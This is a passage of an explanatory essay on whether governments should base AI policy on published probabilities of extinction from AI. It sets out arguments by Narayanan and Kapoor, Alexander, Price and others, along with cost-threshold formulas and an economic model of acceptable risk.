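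The models are thus like Ana and Ben when both had unknowingly looked at the same test. Hearing the same number from the other gave neither of them a reason to change their estimate. Kauk suggests checking whether models would give similar probabilities if developers kept published estimates out of the training data. If they still clustered around 10%, their agreement would be better evidence than it is now, although the models would still have learned about AI from many of the same books and websites.

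## Should governments act on these numbers?

People who spend months on the question can still end up with estimates more than 100 times apart, and governments have to decide what to do about AI in the meantime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think governments should leave these estimates out of their decisions. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they published in 2024 and republished in October 2026, makes an argument with four steps:

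1. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: with past cases, with a theory of how the event would come about, or with a record of accurate forecasts.
2. Nobody can justify a probability of extinction from AI in any of these ways.
3. A government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify its reasons to them.
4. Governments therefore should not base policy on these probabilities.

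### Past cases, theories and records

Narayanan and Kapoor place events on a scale according to how well past cases predict them, with a coin toss at one end. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data it uses, which is good enough for insurance. Political upheavals are harder to predict, and extinction from AI is at the far end. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution help predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff got a thousandfold range from different analogies, which supports their view.

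A theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate the frequency of large ones. Physicists use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin farming worldwide. Together, these estimates give a probability for a disaster nobody has ever seen. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and no comparable theory exists for either.

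Narayanan and Kapoor say that a good record of predicting elections would not make them believe a forecaster who announced that aliens were about to land. They add that exaggerating small risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that, with a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. That figure assumes the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both alike and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. The objection still holds, because nobody has even 1,000 independent questions that resemble extinction.

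They concede several points to the other side. They largely accept that a unique event can have a probability, and they do not object to researchers or companies using forecasts of extinction. They think governments can use forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, and Narayanan advises LEAP. In the preface they added in October 2026, they say they are not accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

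Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless think the numbers mislead, because experts express vague fears as percentages, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for people whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

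### Alexander on stating a number

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that a probability doesn't need a model or a set of past cases behind it. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he imagines a team of experts who conclude that people are unlikely to land on Mars by 2050. A space agency might plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, so a number would be more helpful than the word "unlikely". The number doesn't have to show how much the team knows, because someone can give heads a 50% chance both for a fair coin and for a coin they suspect is biased without knowing which way.

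He adds that a person who knew nothing about AI should give it a 50% chance of destroying the world. Most people find that absurd, which shows that they know something relevant, such as that past technologies have not destroyed the world. The 50% is doubtful, since someone equally ignorant could divide the future into extinction, disempowerment and survival and give each a third. But he is right that people who call a number too high are relying on evidence, and can use it to give their own number.

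This argument supports stating a probability more than it supports acting on one. Alexander's evidence that such numbers are accurate comes from forecasters who predict events like impeachments and soon find out whether they were right.

A related argument is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to answer. A government that refuses to name a probability still makes choices that only some probabilities would justify. If it rejects a measure that would be worthwhile at any risk above 2%, and has no other objection to it, it is acting as if the risk were no higher than 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments not to restrict AI development, because they think restrictions would probably increase existential risk. They left the argument for that claim to a later essay, and a reader asked how they could be so confident if the risk is so hard to estimate.

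### Price on the burden of proof

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that risk managers usually can't meet the second step's demand for justification. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather caused its rubber seals to fail. Engineers at the seals' supplier had wanted to delay the launch, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers consulted by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. Neither group had many launches to go by. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers' figure was much closer.

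Price says that the probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, disputed and based on experts' judgement, but that people have to use them anyway when doing nothing is itself a choice. He admits that AI is a less clear case, because the Challenger engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas no one has yet built the AI systems that worry people most.

Price's main principle is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can ignore it. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights. Anyone who wants to dismiss the danger would therefore have to show that it is extremely unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor instead put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points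 out that both ways of assigning the burden are in use. Emergency rooms treat many people who aren't having a heart attack in order to miss as few real ones as possible, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

The right arrangement for AI depends on what the government wants to do. Price sets a low bar for taking a warning seriously, and a government can take one seriously by funding research or tests, which restrict hardly anyone. A ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify would restrict many people, so Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for reasons is much stronger in that case.

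Their third step also applies to the people who create the risk. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, shares their low opinion of the forecasts. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes her as writing that predictions "are all over the place because we are clueless". But she also says that the people who bear most of the risk don't make the decisions. If a government owes companies reasons for restricting them, it presumably also owes the public reasons for letting those companies endanger people.

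### Harford on what forecasts are for

Harford raises a different objection, that many forecasts are not meant to inform decisions. People make them as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation. Even an accurate forecast can be useless. His example is a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not think seriously about whether customers would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. He asks whether exchanging p(doom) estimates is a good way to start serious conversations about regulating AI or a good way to avoid them.

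Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes a similar complaint, arguing that people should examine the actual routes to catastrophe. It predicts that addressing these routes will take less sweeping measures than either side thinks. Both objections work well against a bare percentage like Hubinger's but are weaker against Carlsmith's premises or LEAP's scenarios, which describe what might happen. A government that has listed the routes to catastrophe still needs some idea of how likely each one is to decide how much to spend on it.

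### Finding the probability at which the choice changes

Governments can often make that decision without agreeing on a probability. Suppose a measure costs K and removes a share r of the risk of a catastrophe, which would cause a loss of L. If p is the probability of catastrophe without the measure, the measure prevents an expected loss of r × p × L. This is more than the cost when p is above

p* = K / (r × L)

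The government then only has to check whether credible estimates lie on both sides of p*. The table shows three invented measures for a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, about a year of world output. It compares each measure's p* with the final medians from the adversarial collaboration, which were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the worried participants.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worthwhile above | At 0.12% | At 20% |
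|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | $5 billion | 10% | 0.05% | Yes | Yes |
| Strict licensing | $500 billion | 25% | 2% | No | Yes |
| Long worldwide halt | $20 trillion | 50% | 40% | No | No |

Both groups should support the tests and oppose the halt, even though their estimates differ widely. Only the licensing decision depends on which group is right, so a better estimate would be worth obtaining for that decision. A reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* commented that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. This is true of every measure whose threshold is below 2% or above 17%.

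Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a stricter version of this approach, in which policies should suit many estimates of the risk and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The safety tests in the table would not meet this standard if their only benefit was to reduce the risk of catastrophe, although both the sceptics and the worried participants should want them.

The threshold is only as reliable as the other numbers in the formula, and a loss of $100 trillion is far too low for extinction. If the government valued each of 8.3 billion lives at $1 million, the loss would be $8.3 quadrillion and every threshold would be 83 times lower. Licensing would then be worthwhile on both estimates, and the halt would be worthwhile on any estimate above 0.48%, so the worried participants should support it. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that once the loss is large enough, even a 1% estimate with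 no sound method behind it will seem to justify stopping AI development.

The share of the risk that a measure removes, r, is at least as hard to estimate as the risk itself. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would make a catastrophe more likely, r is negative for restrictions, and no probability of catastrophe is high enough to justify them.

Forecasters also rarely report the formula's p, the probability without the measure. One of Hanania's readers pointed out that some optimistic forecasters probably assume that governments will act. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 1% with a certain law and 6% without it, and gives the law an 80% chance of passing. Her overall estimate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6%, or 2%. A politician who saw only the 2% might decide that the law was unnecessary, although it would cut the risk by five percentage points.

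### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate a threshold for a much bigger choice. They imagine a planner who wants the best for humanity deciding whether to develop AI that will take over all important economic decisions. Without this AI, consumption grows by 1.75% a year forever. With it, there is a probability p that the AI has the wrong goals and everyone dies immediately. Otherwise, consumption grows much faster, for example by 30% a year.

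Call the total welfare in the future without the takeover W₀ and the total in the good future with it W₁. Extinction counts as zero. The planner is indifferent when (1 − p) × W₁ = W₀, so the largest acceptable risk is

p* = 1 − W₀ / W₁

To add up welfare, Growiec and Prettner need to know how much people gain from getting richer. They measure consumption C as a multiple of the minimum that people need to survive, and give it the value

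u(C) = (C^(1 − θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

The number θ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is 1, the formula becomes ln C, and every doubling of consumption adds the same value. When θ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and the total value can never exceed 1/(θ − 1). The planner also discounts the future, here by 3% a year. The middle column below shows the published results, and the right-hand column shows the results if people today consume only 20 times the survival minimum.

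| θ | Largest acceptable risk, as published | If people now consume 20 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 72% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 2.7% |

(For θ = 1.5, the article's text says 0.0028%, but its table gives a fraction of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

Growiec and Prettner consider a θ of 1.5 realistic. The value of consumption then can't exceed 2, and in their calculation it is already 1.99 for people today. Because faster growth can add almost nothing to this value and extinction would reduce it to zero, the planner accepts hardly any risk.

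But people are this close to the ceiling only because the calculation starts with consumption far above the survival minimum. The published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. For someone who spends $15,000 a year, the minimum would be 32 cents a year. If it were $750, consumption would be 20 times the minimum, as in the right-hand column, and the acceptable risk would rise from 0.28% to 14%.

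With the published figures, the choice of θ can matter more than the choice of forecaster. The planner should go ahead at both the sceptics' 0.12% risk and the worried participants' 20% if θ is 1, and refuse at both if θ is 2. This comparison is rough because neither group's estimate assumes that such an AI exists. Growiec and Prettner warn that economists know little about whether a formula for how individuals spread their consumption over time also describes how much extinction risk humanity should accept. They are more confident that the world spends too little on AI safety, since even a planner who would accept large risks would pay a lot to reduce them.

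### Very small probabilities and very large losses

Some versions of the calculation give answers hardly anyone would accept. If θ is 0.7 and AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year, the good future has infinite value, so the planner would accept a 99.9% chance of immediate extinction for a 0.1% chance of that future. If θ is 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction 196 years after the takeover, because a 3% discount rate gives everything after that date only 0.28% of the total weight.

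The formula K / (r × L) also causes trouble when the loss L is enormous, because the threshold shrinks towards zero as L grows. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live can make L so large that almost any probability justifies almost any cost. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who gets a man to hand over his wallet by promising him an absurdly large reward. Price replies, correctly, that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider those probabilities baseless.

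A small chance of making a difference can still be a good reason to act. In *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis points out that a voter may have only a one-in-a-million chance of deciding an election and still have a good reason to vote. But the voter can work out that chance from the size of the electorate, whereas nobody can work out whether a policy's chance of preventing extinction is one in a million or one in a trillion. Choosing an extremely low number doesn't solve this problem. On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander called it "stupendously overconfident" to suggest that a person might have only a 10^-67 chance of affecting the risk from AI.

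*Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* quotes the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, who argues that a 1% credence in a theory on which the stakes are extremely high makes the expected stakes high, unless another possibility with equally high stakes points the other way. AI policy may well be such an exception, since delaying AI could prevent one catastrophe but could also delay a technology that would have prevented another. If the losses are large enough, a one-in-a-billion difference between those two probabilities determines which policy has the better expected outcome, and no forecaster can estimate either probability that precisely.

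If a government ignored every risk below one in a million, whether it acted would depend on how its officials had divided up the risks. It would ignore ten separate risks of one in two million, although together they come to about one in 200,000.
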